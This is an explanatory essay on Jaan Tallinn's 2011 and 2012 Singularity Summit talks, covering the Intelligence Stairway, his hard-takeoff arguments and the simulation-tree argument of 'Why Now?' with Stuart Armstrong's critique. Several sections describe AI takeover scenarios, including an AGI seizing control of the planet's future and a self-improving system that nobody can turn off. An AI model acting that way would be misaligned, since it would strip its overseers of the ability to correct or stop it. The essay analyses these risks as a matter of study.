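# Jaan Tallinn's Singularity Summit talks of 2011 and 2012

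## What did Jaan Tallinn argue at the 2011 summit, and what was the "Intelligence Stairway"?

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, and one of the founding engineers of the internet telephone service Skype. He took a degree in theoretical physics at the University of Tartu in 1996, according to Edge's *Jaan Tallinn*. He spent about a decade making computer games, as he later told Edge, before becoming known for the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype. In October 2011 he spoke in New York at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit for research on safe advanced AI. The institute had founded the summit in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial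 Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put attendance at the second summit at about 600. Later summits regularly drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*.

The word "singularity" became popular partly through a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In a passage that the news site PhysOrg reprinted in *The future cometh* (2011), Vinge expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and compared this change to the rise of human life on Earth. Tallinn thought it could come about through artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can do. An AGI could presumably also design better machines, which could design still better ones, in a runaway process called an intelligence explosion. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion too fast for people to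 react to or correct, while a soft takeoff leaves them time. Whether AI could improve itself that quickly was already disputed. Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known theorist, had argued about it online in late 2008.

An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about these risks at the first summit. In the transcript, IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he grades risks by how many people they affect, how badly they affect them, and how likely they are. Existential risks rank highest on the first two measures.

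### The New York talk

Tallinn's 2011 talk was called "Balancing the trichotomy: individual vs. society vs. universe", according to both MIRI and a LessWrong index, the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. The summit was held on 15 and 16 October at the 92nd Street Y, according to The Kurzweil Library's June 2011 announcement, *Singularity Summit 2011*. "The Intelligence Stairway" is a different lecture, which Tallinn gave in Cambridge, Vancouver and Sydney in 2012.

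The 2011 summit in New York was very probably Tallinn's first as a speaker, although the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, stated in 2012 that he had spoken at the summit "since 2010". Neither MIRI's list nor the LessWrong index has a Tallinn talk for 2010. Both evidently have gaps, but their agreement is some evidence because they are not copies of each other. MIRI's list includes a 2010 talk by Yudkowsky that the index lacks, and the index includes a debate on emulating biological systems that MIRI's list lacks. Nathan Labenz, who gave the opening remarks at the 2012 summit, interviewed Tallinn on stage in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* and said that they had first met eight years before, when Tallinn gave a summit talk, which would have been in 2010. But Labenz was speaking from memory, and he is more likely to have been off by a year than both lists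 are to have missed a talk. Lifeboat may have confused two dates, since it also dates Tallinn's large donations to the institute from 2010.

Second-hand accounts of the argument come from a summary by the technology site Singularity Hub and from viewers' comments on the recording, posted under *Official videos from the Singularity Summit* on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The talk dealt with how the interests of an individual, present society and the future (the "universe" of the title) can conflict. Anyone deciding how to spend a working life has to balance them. Tallinn had a personal reason to raise the question. In the summit talk that Labenz remembered, Tallinn said he had just finished what would probably be the most successful project of his life and was trying to work out what to do next.

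Tallinn sorted people, or at least their concerns, into levels, apparently following the order in the title. One viewer understood "Level 2" people to be those who maximise their social status instead of doing what is best for future society. Tallinn coined the name "CL3 Generation" for people at Level 3, who put the future first. Singularity Hub wrote of "Level 3" risks, but viewers who commented used the number for people and what they care about.

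His own answer to the conflict was donating, research and evangelising. His software career helped with the evangelising because, as he explained in 2018, it had left him with a "brand" he could attach to arguments that he believed and that people would otherwise have ignored. He also wanted AI developers to ask not only how to build an AGI but how to make it do what we want. These are separate problems, since a machine can be extremely good at reaching a goal that nobody would have chosen on reflection. The Singularity Institute called the second, neglected problem "Friendly AI". In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange from that May with a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Tallinn said that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out this problem. The developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of it.

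In *Existential Risk*, a later piece for Edge, Tallinn explains more fully why the future should take priority. He describes himself as a "convinced consequentialist", someone who judges actions by their outcomes, and says people should look for the areas where their own extra effort changes the most. He grants that inequality and global warming are very important, but says he could not have made a significant difference to them. The consequentialist premise gives the future great weight, provided that one counts people who do not exist yet. The premise about extra effort depends partly on Tallinn's own position. He had money, a reputation and influence among programmers when hardly anyone was working on the problem, so a climate scientist could accept both premises and reasonably go on studying the climate.

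That is also a reason to distrust the numbering, and viewers had others. Several called the talk excellent, but one of them wondered whether Level 2 people would take offence, since the labels implied that they were inferior however often Tallinn denied it. Another thought the idea of levels was poorly motivated but found the division into three unordered areas of concern solid. The label "CL3 Generation" was the least well received. It reminded one commenter of Scientology's ranks, and a group at dinner afterwards took far too long to remember what the C stood for. These critics were friendly to Tallinn. When one commenter named his talk as a favourite, another joked that this surely had nothing to do with Tallinn paying a large part of that commenter's salary. Strangers would presumably have been more critical of the labels, and of the assumption that AGI will be the turning point for the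 future.

### The Intelligence Stairway

Tallinn took up that assumption in his 2012 lecture. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) reports the version he gave on 1 February for Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. The most exact statement is in *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences* (Tallinn, 2012), the abstract for a lecture at the University of British Columbia two weeks later. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that Tallinn co-founded, announced the Sydney version in a notice dated 19 July, also titled *The Intelligence Stairway* (CSER, 2012).

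The stairway is a history of what steers the planet. At each step, whatever is steering produces a more powerful successor and then loses control to it.

The stairway begins about four billion years ago, when physical systems appeared that could copy themselves. Their competition started evolution, which Tallinn treats as a set of optimising processes. These processes push the living world towards self-replicators that are better at replicating, although there is no mind behind them.

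Evolution then produced humans. In Tallinn's terms, the "optimisation power" of humans, working through technology, exceeded that of evolution. A species needs many generations to grow thicker fur, but people can sew a coat in a day. He calls this a phase change, by analogy with abrupt physical shifts such as water turning to ice.

Tallinn then asks whether computers that become smarter than the people who made them could do to human technology what human technology did to evolution. If so, the planet enters a phase driven by AGI, the intelligence explosion, and people no longer decide what happens to it. Concrete Playground's *Intelligence Stairway*, a listing for the Sydney lecture, puts the threshold at the moment when technological development can sustain itself without human input.

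Loveless numbers the steps differently and makes humans the third. That fits if the stairs alternate between agents and the processes they start, so that replicators lead to evolution, humans to technological progress, and AGI to the intelligence explosion. A more important difference is that Loveless defines AGI as machines with self-awareness. The argument does not need this and is better without it, since evolution shaped life on Earth for billions of years without being aware of anything. Control passes from one step to the next through the power to change the world in some direction, which does not require awareness.

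Tallinn expected the last step to appear as a sudden global ecological catastrophe. He explained in 2018 that humans are very picky about their environment. A temperature change of a hundred degrees, tiny by astronomical standards, would kill us within minutes. An AI has no such needs. It has no reason of its own to keep the air breathable or the planet cool, and it may well not do so if its projects require a great deal of energy and matter. People at the summits had discussed an extreme version of this for years. In 2007 Bailey found them wondering whether a superintelligence would turn the whole Earth, "including the messy organic bits like us", into computronium, matter arranged for computing. An AI could do such harm without malice, just as human technology has already wiped out many species, mostly as a side effect of farming, building and trade.

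The history supports the forecast only in part. It contains one completed handover of the relevant kind, from evolution to humans, which shows that a process can produce something that surpasses it. It gives little support to the idea of a sudden handover, since more than two million years passed between the first stone tools and the first steam engines. It also doesn't show what aims the successor will have, because human designers can at least try to choose them, which evolution could not do. Tallinn is suitably cautious in his abstract, where he writes that models indicate the explosion "may" lead to a catastrophe. In Loveless's report, catastrophe is almost inevitable once a machine can take control of its own destiny. That stronger claim requires the further premise that nobody will have managed to give the machine aims that include our survival.

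Tallinn saw two ways out. One was collaboration with AGI, the Friendly AI approach, in which developers make sure that the machine's goals match people's. The other was to keep AI systems in narrow domains so that AGI is never developed. He thought the second was more pragmatic and said it would require a "practical safety protocol" for developers.

The protocol was meant to prevent accidents. According to Loveless, Tallinn told the Cambridge audience that AGI was most likely to emerge inadvertently, from a bug in an AI program, and that perhaps 300 people in the world were able to create it. He wanted policy-makers to regulate against such an accident. This part of the lecture has aged worst, because the largest AI companies now pursue AGI on purpose, with many thousands of staff, and sell general-purpose models. A rule that keeps AI narrow would now forbid the product these companies intend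 to build, rather than prevent an accident during work on something else. The worry about accidents has held up better than the remedy. By 2018 Tallinn had a more concrete version, in which a laboratory experiments with systems that learn how to learn, and one of them suddenly gets good enough at it that nobody can turn it off.

### Three arguments for a hard takeoff

Such an accident is dangerous because it happens so fast. If control passed to machines over a century, people could notice mistakes and correct them. Tallinn had argued that the transition could be fast in London in April 2011, half a year before the New York talk, at a discussion of *Transcendent Man*, a film about Kurzweil, as Wood (2011) describes in *Future technology*. A recurring hope in the film is that people will merge with their machines, as they have in a small way with spectacles and pacemakers. Tallinn's slides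 showed AI as an intercity train approaching at several hundred kilometres an hour, which would be hard to hitch a ride on. Merging presupposes a soft, or gradual, takeoff, and he gave three reasons why we might not get one.

Tallinn started with a common criticism of Kurzweil, who predicts superhuman AI by extending exponential trends in technology. Few people believe that such trends continue forever, so critics reject his prediction too. Tallinn answered that the shape of the curve is irrelevant, because technology only has to reach the point where computers are better than humans at writing software. Whether progress is steady or uneven, it will reach that point unless it stalls first, and machines can then work on the software that makes them intelligent. This answers the criticism well, but it leaves open what happens afterward, because better programmers bring about an explosion only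 if each improvement doesn't make the next one much harder to find.

From 2026, the point looks more like a gradual transition. Language models write working software every day, but they learned to do it over several years, some kinds of programming well before others. Their abilities also lie mostly in billions of numbers adjusted by training, which even a brilliant programmer cannot clean up like ordinary code. The loop that Tallinn described still exists, since a model that writes good research code helps to produce its successor, but it depends on experiments and long training runs, which take time. Tallinn had allowed for something like this by 2018. He said that deep learning might produce systems at or above human level that still could not understand themselves. In that case there would be no immediate danger of a fast takeoff in a laboratory, though humans would still have lost their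 place as the smartest planners on the planet. He continued to see runaway self-improvement as one possible way for things to go massively wrong, but he was less certain than before that it was the main one.

Tallinn also argued that finding the right algorithm can make a tremendous difference and may take the world by surprise. His example was Andrew Wiles, who in 1993 announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem more than three centuries old. Another researcher might do the same for AI. But Wiles's proof was less sudden than it seems, and it surprised the outside world largely because people had not been following its development. He built on decades of other mathematicians' work, kept his own effort secret for years, and needed another year after the announcement to fix a gap in the proof.

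AI has since had a discovery of roughly this kind. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that most large language models use. It changed the field over years, as companies trained larger and larger versions. Much of the gain followed "scaling laws", fairly regular relations between the computing power that goes into a model and how well it performs. This gradual progress so far is some evidence against a takeoff from a single insight. But someone could still discover a better algorithm, and far more hardware would be available to run it than in 2011.

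Tallinn's remaining argument was about hardware. Computers keep getting faster while the AI algorithm stays unsolved, which creates what he called a "massive hardware overhang". The first AI would then probably run on a machine "several orders of magnitude faster than needed for human level intelligence", with a whole internet of other computers to take over. If computing speed doubles every two years, a common version of Moore's law, then twenty years bring ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude. For an overhang of that size, hardware good enough for human-level AI would have to exist for some two decades before anyone found the algorithm. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's would then do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

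A reader of Wood's post objected in 2014 that Kurzweil had already included the overhang in his estimates. He may have, but he was estimating when AI would arrive, while Tallinn's point concerns how fast things move after that. The way AI developed has counted against Tallinn's argument. Scaling laws gave companies a reason to use new chips as soon as they could get them, so hardware did not pile up for decades while the algorithm was missing. A smaller overhang remains, in a form Tallinn did not describe. Training a large model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has the machines to run a great many copies at once.

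None of these arguments gives a probability, and the London panellists all admitted to being very unsure. In Cambridge, Tallinn argued that AGI deserved attention because the chance of it emerging was unknown but above zero. That argument is too weak, because the same is true of many disasters that aren't worth working on. Wood did better by supposing a risk of only 5 per cent for a hard takeoff within twenty years, and asking who would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing. Wood also cited the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954 at Bikini Atoll, which produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 6 because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the device would not react. The test is a fair warning about expert confidence in new technology. But the 5 per cent was a supposition, and how much effort the problem deserved in 2011 depended heavily on whether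 the true figure was closer to that or to one in a million.

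## How does the argument of "Why Now?" work?

Tallinn returned to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in October 2012 with a talk called "Why Now? A Quest in Metaphysics". He assumed a hard takeoff and asked why we should be alive to see one. MIRI lists the talk directly after Hanson's, which was about a society of emulated minds. Hanson's scenarios needed a soft takeoff, so Tallinn said he would look at the other case. He had half an hour for ideas from philosophy, physics and computer science, and presented them as a cartoon about a programmer called Fred, who hitchhikes to see a professor and picks up pieces of the argument from people he meets.

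### A suspicious piece of luck

*Why Now?* (2012) begins with a remark by Anna Salamon, who ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. As Tallinn retells it, someone who wins a lottery at odds of 10 per cent should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of 10 to the power of minus 60 should assume they have misunderstood the rules.

Suppose, for example, that before the draw you saw a one-in-a-million chance that you had misread the rules and that everybody wins. Winning the easy lottery raises that chance to only about one in 100,000, but winning the hard one raises the odds in favour of a misreading to about 10<sup>54</sup> to one.

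To Tallinn, living just before a technological singularity looked like winning the hard lottery. In the cartoon, a mathematics professor predicts on television an intelligence explosion that will level off only when all available matter has become computronium. The professor calls this the most important moment since the Big Bang. Tallinn later adds that the era after the singularity should last at least a trillion trillion times as long as the era before it. A moment picked at random from such a history would have about one chance in 10<sup>24</sup> of falling before the singularity, let alone in the last few decades before it. Tallinn does not calculate odds for our own case, and the figure of 10<sup>-60</sup> applies only to Salamon's lottery.

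Tallinn assumes the intelligence explosion without arguing for it at length. The professor points to the exponential growth of computers and to slow human thinking as the present bottleneck. Fred sets out to "debug" this theory, but on the road he learns why anyone should find themselves living at such a time. The abstract for a repeat of the talk in London that December, *Singularity Saturday, with Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson* (2012), lists the explosion among the ideas Tallinn combines into his model. Anyone who doubts that an explosion is coming therefore doesn't need to explain the improbable luck of living at such a time.

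The talk discusses risk only briefly. According to the professor, some outcomes of the explosion could be wonderful, while in others an expanding cloud of computronium devours our bodies, or something even worse happens. Programmers determine the outcome, because they shape the machine that becomes humanity's last invention. Fred takes this personally because his company is developing the next generation of computers.

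Written out, the argument has seven premises and a conclusion.

1. An intelligence explosion is coming within decades, and it may be the biggest event in the history of the universe.
2. The experiences we should expect to have are the common ones.
3. People are algorithms that run on brains, in a world that a computer could in principle model.
4. A person who exists in several identical copies cannot tell which copy they are.
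5. The universe is large enough to contain many copies of us, and even if it is infinite, some experiences are more common than others.
6. Some civilisations survive long enough to run detailed simulations of history, and they run a great many.
7. Superintelligences use such simulations to find one another, and their method produces far more moments shortly before a singularity than long before one.

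It follows that lives shortly before a singularity are common, and we should not be very surprised to be living them.

### Traffic lanes

The driver who picks Fred up gets stuck in a traffic jam and tells him about a paper on the subject. In *Cars in the next lane really do go faster*, Bostrom (2000) argues that drivers who believe the next lane is faster are usually right. He was answering two researchers who had treated this belief, common among Canadian drivers, as an illusion. Cars bunch up in the slow lane, so it holds more of them, and most drivers at any moment are in it. If a stretch of road has 30 cars in the slow lane and 10 in the fast one, three-quarters of the drivers are right to think that the other lane is moving faster.

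Bostrom's general rule is that observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. This is a form of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's existence as an observer at a particular place and time. Bostrom also applies anthropic reasoning to the origin of life. We had to find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, however rare such planets are, so we can infer little from its evolution here about how often it evolves elsewhere.

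Tallinn changes the rule by counting moments instead of people. Driving in a slow lane takes longer, so it fills more pages in what he calls a photo album of experiences. He then imagines sorting every human experience, past, present and future, into the lanes of one highway. Most experiences are in the crowded lanes, so we should expect ours to be there too. Fred, as a man suddenly responsible for the fate of the universe, seems to be in one of the emptiest lanes, and he wonders whether it might be fuller than it looks.

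The rule is much safer for cars on a real road than for experiences in the universe, because nobody can count all the experiences. Tallinn needs several more premises to say anything about where they are concentrated.

### Algorithms and copies

A pool player gives Fred the next premise. About 200 years ago, John Dalton proposed that atoms behave like tiny billiard balls. If so, anyone who knew their positions and velocities could calculate where they would end up. Brains are made of atoms too, and they turn electrical signals from the senses into electrical signals to the muscles. A step-by-step procedure that does this is an algorithm. Tallinn says that for practical purposes we are that algorithm, and that we would probably feel no difference if it ran on other hardware.

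Tallinn considers an objection from quantum physics. Quantum events are random, but a computer model can include randomness, and he knows of no physical process that a computer could not model, at least in principle. This supports the claim that a computer could reproduce what a brain does, but it doesn't establish that the computer would have experiences. That is a further philosophical assumption, and the argument needs it because simulated people without experiences would not count as traffic in Tallinn's highway analogy.

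Fred then spends two nights at a sleep laboratory. A scientist tells him afterwards that a machine copied him and his room on the first night and merged the two versions on the second. Fred remembers one ordinary day. Tallinn says it would have been absurd for Fred to ask that day whether he was in the left room or the right one, because he was in both.

That is stronger than the argument requires. To count experiences, it is enough that neither Fred can tell from what he sees which one he is, and someone could accept this while insisting that there were two separate Freds, each in one room. Tallinn kept to the stronger view, though, and it affects how he thinks about simulation. In *Coronavirus, Existential Risk, and AI* (2020), the physicist Steve Hsu asked him about the possibility that we live in a simulation, and he answered "50/50". He added that if we are spread over many places, some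 of our copies are simulated and others are physical, so the question becomes what fraction are simulated, which makes it less dramatic.

### A very large universe

Another hitchhiker, a cosmologist, explains where copies of Fred could exist. He tells Fred that patterns in the cosmic background radiation are signs that the universe is very large, perhaps infinite. What we once took for the whole universe is only one cell of it, called a Hubble volume. The physical properties of our cell also seem finely tuned for stars, planets and life. Either some process tuned them, or the universe is varied enough to contain cells with every possible combination of properties. Tallinn takes up the second possibility and calls such a universe a multiverse. If it is big enough, some of its cells contain people exactly like us having exactly our experiences.

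The two pieces of evidence support different parts of the argument. For there to be copies of us, the universe needs to be large enough for the same arrangements of matter to recur, but the physical settings don't need to vary from cell to cell. Someone unconvinced by fine-tuning can therefore still accept this part of the argument.

Tallinn calls the possibility of an infinite universe a weak point in the argument. If every lane of the highway holds infinitely many experiences, each experience in a crowded lane can be paired with one in a sparser lane. In that sense all lanes are equally full, and no experience is more typical than another. Tallinn replies that we lose lotteries more often than we win them, so either the multiverse is finite or frequency matters even in an infinite one.

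The reply shows that we need a way to compare frequencies, but it doesn't provide one. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, describes one that uses densities. For a sphere of radius R around some point, f(A) is the fraction of all observations inside it that are of kind A. The value that f(A) approaches as R grows without limit is how typical such observations are, even if their total number is infinite. For people in a simulation, the sphere is centred on the computer running it, at the bottom level of reality.

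### The simulation argument

By lunchtime Fred has reached a restaurant, where the waiter hands him a menu with three options. They come from a paper that Bostrom published in 2003, and he must pick at least one:

- humans are very likely to die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage, with the technology to simulate their own past;
- posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their history;
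- we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

This is the simulation argument, which compares the number of simulated people with the number of real ones. Suppose that one civilisation in ten reaches the posthuman stage and that each of these runs 1,000 simulations, with as many people in each as in its real history. On average there are then 100 simulated histories for every real one, and about 99 per cent of all people are simulated. As Bostrom explains, none of these people can tell whether they are simulated. If they all guess that they are, nearly everyone guesses right. To avoid that conclusion, one has to assume that extremely few civilisations survive to the posthuman stage or that extremely few of those that do want to run simulations.

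Tallinn rejects the first option because it would require practically all humans throughout the multiverse to die out in time, which he finds unlikely and "overly pessimistic". But the option could be pessimistic and still be true. A huge multiverse makes it likely that some civilisations survive, but his own rule about frequency depends on the share that survive. His model supports a better answer, because it needs a superintelligence to survive rather than the species that built it. An intelligence explosion that killed every human could still leave behind something that runs simulations.

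Tallinn argues against the second option because it would require all our descendants, biological or artificial, to lose interest in the history of the universe. He says this interest is currently growing, and he shows a recent simulation of the universe by Harvard scientists. Such models contain no people, so they are weak evidence that anyone will want to simulate human history in detail. His stronger argument is that, in a computable universe, even a superintelligence might have to run simulations to predict and plan, whether or not it cared about the past.

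That leaves the third option, to which Tallinn is more committed than Bostrom, who invented the argument. Bostrom gives it a "substantial probability" but sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three options, and thinks many people who find one of them obvious are overconfident. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, allows for the possibility that such simulations are technically impossible and gets a probability just below 50 per cent.

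Even if we are simulated, that doesn't answer Tallinn's question, "Why now?" Simulators might replay all of history evenly, in which case the early twenty-first century would be as small a share of the simulations as it is of the original history. Tallinn therefore needs a reason for them to simulate this period more often than others.

### The simulation tree

Tallinn's reason is that superintelligences may be lonely, or at least interested in meeting others. Light is slow for a mind that thinks very fast, and signals can never reach the distant parts of the multiverse. Travelling in search of company would waste an enormous amount of energy. But a superintelligence in a computable universe is a computation, so another superintelligence could run the same computation and talk to that mind without travelling. Tallinn says that if each accurately simulates the other, the exchange could be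 indistinguishable from communication between the physical originals.

But neither knows in advance whom to simulate. Tallinn proposes that a superintelligence searches the space of possible minds by simulating many possible superintelligences and picking out the interesting ones. In *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026), an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, he explained more directly why the search involves people like us. He said that simulating a distant region with a mature civilisation requires modelling how that civilisation came about, and therefore modelling many versions of the twenty-first century.

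Many of the histories share a long past, so computing each one from the beginning would be wasteful. In the talk, the superintelligence instead simulates one history up to the creation of a superintelligence, goes back one step, and runs it forward again with a small difference. Then it goes back two steps, and so on. Tallinn compares this to erasing the last frame of a video and drawing it differently, then the last two frames. Programmers call this a tree search. The histories form a simulation tree, with a trunk for the past they share and more and more branches towards the end.

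A small example, which is not in the talk, shows how strongly this favours the end. If history has 11 stages, the last of them just before the singularity, and each stage leads to two versions of the next, then there is one version of the first stage, two of the second, four of the third, and so on up to 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 of the eleventh. The tree contains 2<sup>11</sup> − 1 = 2,047 stage-runs, each a simulation of one stage.

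| Simulation | Stage-runs in total | Stage-runs in the last stage | Share in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unbranched history | 11 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 1,024 separate histories | 11,264 | 1,024 | 9.1% |
| Tree with two branches at each step | 2,047 | 1,024 | 50.0% |

The tree produces the same 1,024 endings as the separate histories with less than a fifth of the work. It saves work only on the earlier stages, so the last stage makes up half of all the stage-runs, and the last three make up 1,792 of the 2,047, or just over seven-eighths. Running more simulations is not enough to concentrate the runs in the late stages, since the 1,024 separate histories run every stage equally often.

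More branching increases the crowding. With b branches at each step and many stages, the last stage holds about 1 − 1/b of the total, which is two-thirds for three branches and nine-tenths for ten. The example assumes that all stages are equally long and equally populated, and that every branch reaches the end. Tallinn doesn't specify the length of a step in his version, so his model doesn't show whether the crowd is in the last century before the singularity or the last second.

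If the search concentrates on times like ours, far more people find themselves just before a singularity than Fred thought. He had counted only one physical history, in which the years before the singularity are few. For a human observer, the singularity becomes "the norm, not the exception", in the words of the London abstract. The model explains why so many people would find themselves just before a singularity, but it gives no independent reason to think that one is coming.

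Bostrom has since described another reason why someone in an unusual position, like Fred, might suspect that he is simulated. Simulators might be especially interested in influential people and simulate them in full, while simulating the people around them more crudely. Tallinn's tree repeats whole histories, including everybody alive near the end of them, so it does not depend on anyone finding Fred interesting.

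### Reasons to carry on as before

Tallinn warned the audience that none of this was "a license to go crazy" and treat the world as if it didn't exist. One of his two reasons for behaving as though we were in a physical universe is that our actions have consequences even in a simulation. Whoever runs it presumably cares about the results, so we can influence their world by changing those results. In the tree search, the result they are looking for is the superintelligence at the end of each branch. Programmers like Fred would have the most influence over it, so Fred is still responsible after discovering that he may be simulated. But the simulators could care about what kind of mind emerges without caring what happens to the people in the simulation.

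The other reason comes from Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute. Suppose you believe that you are Napoleon and know that most people who believe this are in mental institutions. Vassar said you should still act as Napoleon would, because if you really are him, your actions matter a great deal. Similarly, some of our copies live in the physical universe, where no simulator is watching and their actions have cosmic consequences. They run the same algorithm as we do, so they make the same choices. If we stopped caring about the world because it was probably simulated, they would stop too, even though their world is not simulated.

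This second reason doesn't rely on guesses about what simulators want, and it holds even if physical copies are a small minority, as long as enough depends on them. Bostrom similarly concludes that people in a simulation should do roughly what they would do outside one, including brushing their teeth and being kind to other people and animals.

Fred's three tools for his journey were empiricism, logic and scepticism. Tallinn returned to scepticism at the end, telling the audience that everything he had presented was "just a hypothesis" and that he was sure more convincing ones would follow. He had looked only at how we might be spread out in space, and suggested that someone might next consider how we could be spread out in time.

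## Does the argument of "Why Now?" hold up, and how was it received?

The most detailed reply to "Why Now?" came from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who spoke at the same summit. Armstrong called the talk beautiful and told his readers on LessWrong to watch it before reading on. He doubted one inference, arguing that although most people in the simulation tree live shortly before a singularity, that alone doesn't show that people who see what we see are in such a tree.

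### Counting people like us

Armstrong used a rule called the self-indication assumption (SIA). It starts with how likely each possible world seemed before you considered your own existence, and multiplies that by the number of observers in it who are indistinguishable from you. If two worlds seemed equally likely, and one has three such observers while the other has one, the first becomes three times as likely as the second. In symbols:

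P<sub>SIA</sub>(N = n and X = x) = n · P(N = n and X = x) / Norm

N is the number of observers indistinguishable from you, X is any other feature of the world, and P is the ordinary probability. Norm is the average value of N, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

SIA favours worlds with many people like you, and favours other populations only so far as they tend to be large in the same worlds, though people often think it favours large populations in general. Armstrong imagines someone who doesn't know whether their planet has rings, where life on ringed planets evolves independently of life on ringless ones. SIA raises that person's estimate of how common life is on both kinds. Once they look up and see rings, their estimate for ringless planets falls back to its ordinary value, because nobody on those planets could be them.

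He also gives a small numerical model in which a population was 3 in the past. Between past and present, and again between present and future, it rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, each with equal probability. That makes nine possible series, each with an ordinary probability of 1/9. If the present population stands in for N, its average is 3, so a series with a present population of 4 has an adjusted probability of 4 × 1/9 ÷ 3 = 4/27. For present populations of 3 and 2, the adjusted probabilities are 3/27 and 2/27.

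Before counting anyone, you should therefore expect slightly more than 3 people around you. If you then count 4, the remaining series are (3,4,3), (3,4,4) and (3,4,5). Each had a probability of 4/27 before the count, so they are still equally likely, as they would be under ordinary probability. Once you know the size of your own group, SIA doesn't change your predictions about the future.

Tallinn's tree shows that most simulated people are in the last stage. But we already know that we live in the early twenty-first century, and the question is whether this stage is the last one. The number of people at other stages is irrelevant to that question.

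### Five possible worlds

Armstrong compares five worlds. W1, the world from Tallinn's talk, is a tree with eight civilisations at the last stage, which is ours. If the tree has four stages and doubles from each to the next, it has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 civilisations in total, and the other worlds can be worked out from W1. The fractions are averages, and the last column assumes that all five worlds were equally likely beforehand.

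| World | Civilisations at our stage | Civilisations at all stages | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1: tree that ends at our stage | 8 | 15 | 25.3% |
| W2: same tree with one more stage after ours | 8 | 31 | 25.3% |
| W3: shape of W2, total of W1 | 3.9 | 15 | 12.2% |
| W4: unbranched histories, as many at our stage as in W1 | 8 | 32 | 25.3% |
| W5: unbranched histories, total of W1 | 3.75 | 15 | 11.9% |

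SIA counts against W3 and W5, which have fewer people like us. It gives no reason to prefer W1 to W2, where the singularity is further off, or to W4, where there is no tree, so anyone who prefers W1 to those two must have thought it more likely from the start.

Armstrong suggests a starting assumption that would help Tallinn. If larger total populations are less likely, whatever the shape of the world, then W2 and W4 become less likely relative to W1 because they have twice as many civilisations. But the same assumption also favours worlds where a superintelligence simulates only the people close to a singularity and fills in earlier history with general statistics. Such a world could have eight civilisations at our stage and no others, and would be favoured over the tree. A world where the superintelligence simulated only humans, and no aliens, would do better still, and one where it simulated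 only you would do best. Only a very low prior probability keeps such worlds from being the most likely.

This weakens Tallinn's argument less than it seems to. A superintelligence that skipped early history would also produce many lives shortly before a singularity, so his question would still have an answer, though that answer would not be the tree.

He could also reject SIA. His talk relied on Bostrom's rule about randomly selected observers, known as the self-sampling assumption (SSA). SSA uses the share of observers who are like you instead of their number. That share is 8 out of 15 in W1 and about a quarter in each of the other worlds. With equal starting odds, W1 then has a probability of 34 per cent and the others about 16 or 17 per cent each. The tree is the most likely single world, but the others are more likely in total.

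A good deal therefore depends on the choice of rule, which philosophers have not settled. Carlsmith's Oxford thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), argues that SIA is better. The best-known objection to SIA is the "Presumptuous Philosopher" thought experiment. Physicists have two equally good theories, and the philosopher tells them not to bother with an experiment, because the theory with a trillion times as many people must be a trillion times as likely. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting even this conclusion.

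Much of Tallinn's puzzle also disappears under SIA. An enormous future after the singularity doesn't make a world less probable under that rule, as long as the world contains enough people like us. Under SSA, such a future makes us improbably early, which is what Tallinn set out to explain. SSA therefore gives his tree some support but also makes it seem necessary in the first place. SIA does favour worlds with many simulations of people like us, whether or not those simulations form a tree.

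Armstrong holds the minority view that only decisions, not probabilities, are meaningful in such cases. He also warns that SIA breaks down with infinite populations, which Tallinn's multiverse may well contain. On Armstrong's view, the soundest part of the talk may be its ending, where Tallinn asks how we should act if some of our copies are physical and others are not.

### Too far from the end

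A LessWrong commenter who loved the talk raised a different objection. If the number of simulated people grows exponentially up to the singularity, we ought to find ourselves a fraction of a second before it, not years or decades.

The arithmetic supports this. In a long tree that doubles at every step, only about 2<sup>−k</sup> of all simulated moments are k or more steps from the end. No singularity had arrived by late 2026, so Tallinn's audience was at least fourteen years away from one. If each step lasts a year, about one moment in 16,384 is that early. If each step lasts 25 days, the odds are worse than the 10<sup>−60</sup> of Salamon's hard lottery. Tallinn compared a step to one frame of a video. With steps that short, his explanation would make our position far stranger than it seemed without it.

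Longer steps solve the problem. If they last fourteen years, half of all moments are at least as early as the talk. Long steps are also somewhat plausible, because a superintelligence that rewound history by one second would get nearly the same machine again. It might have to go back decades to get a machine with different designers and aims. But Tallinn didn't make this argument, and without an independent estimate of how far back one must go, it is too easy to choose a step length that fits the date of the talk.

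### Which minds are worth simulating?

The same commenter wondered why superintelligences would spend much of their computing power on people, since they are presumably more interested in minds like their own. If they devote only a small fraction of their resources to the time before the singularity, we are still in a rare position.

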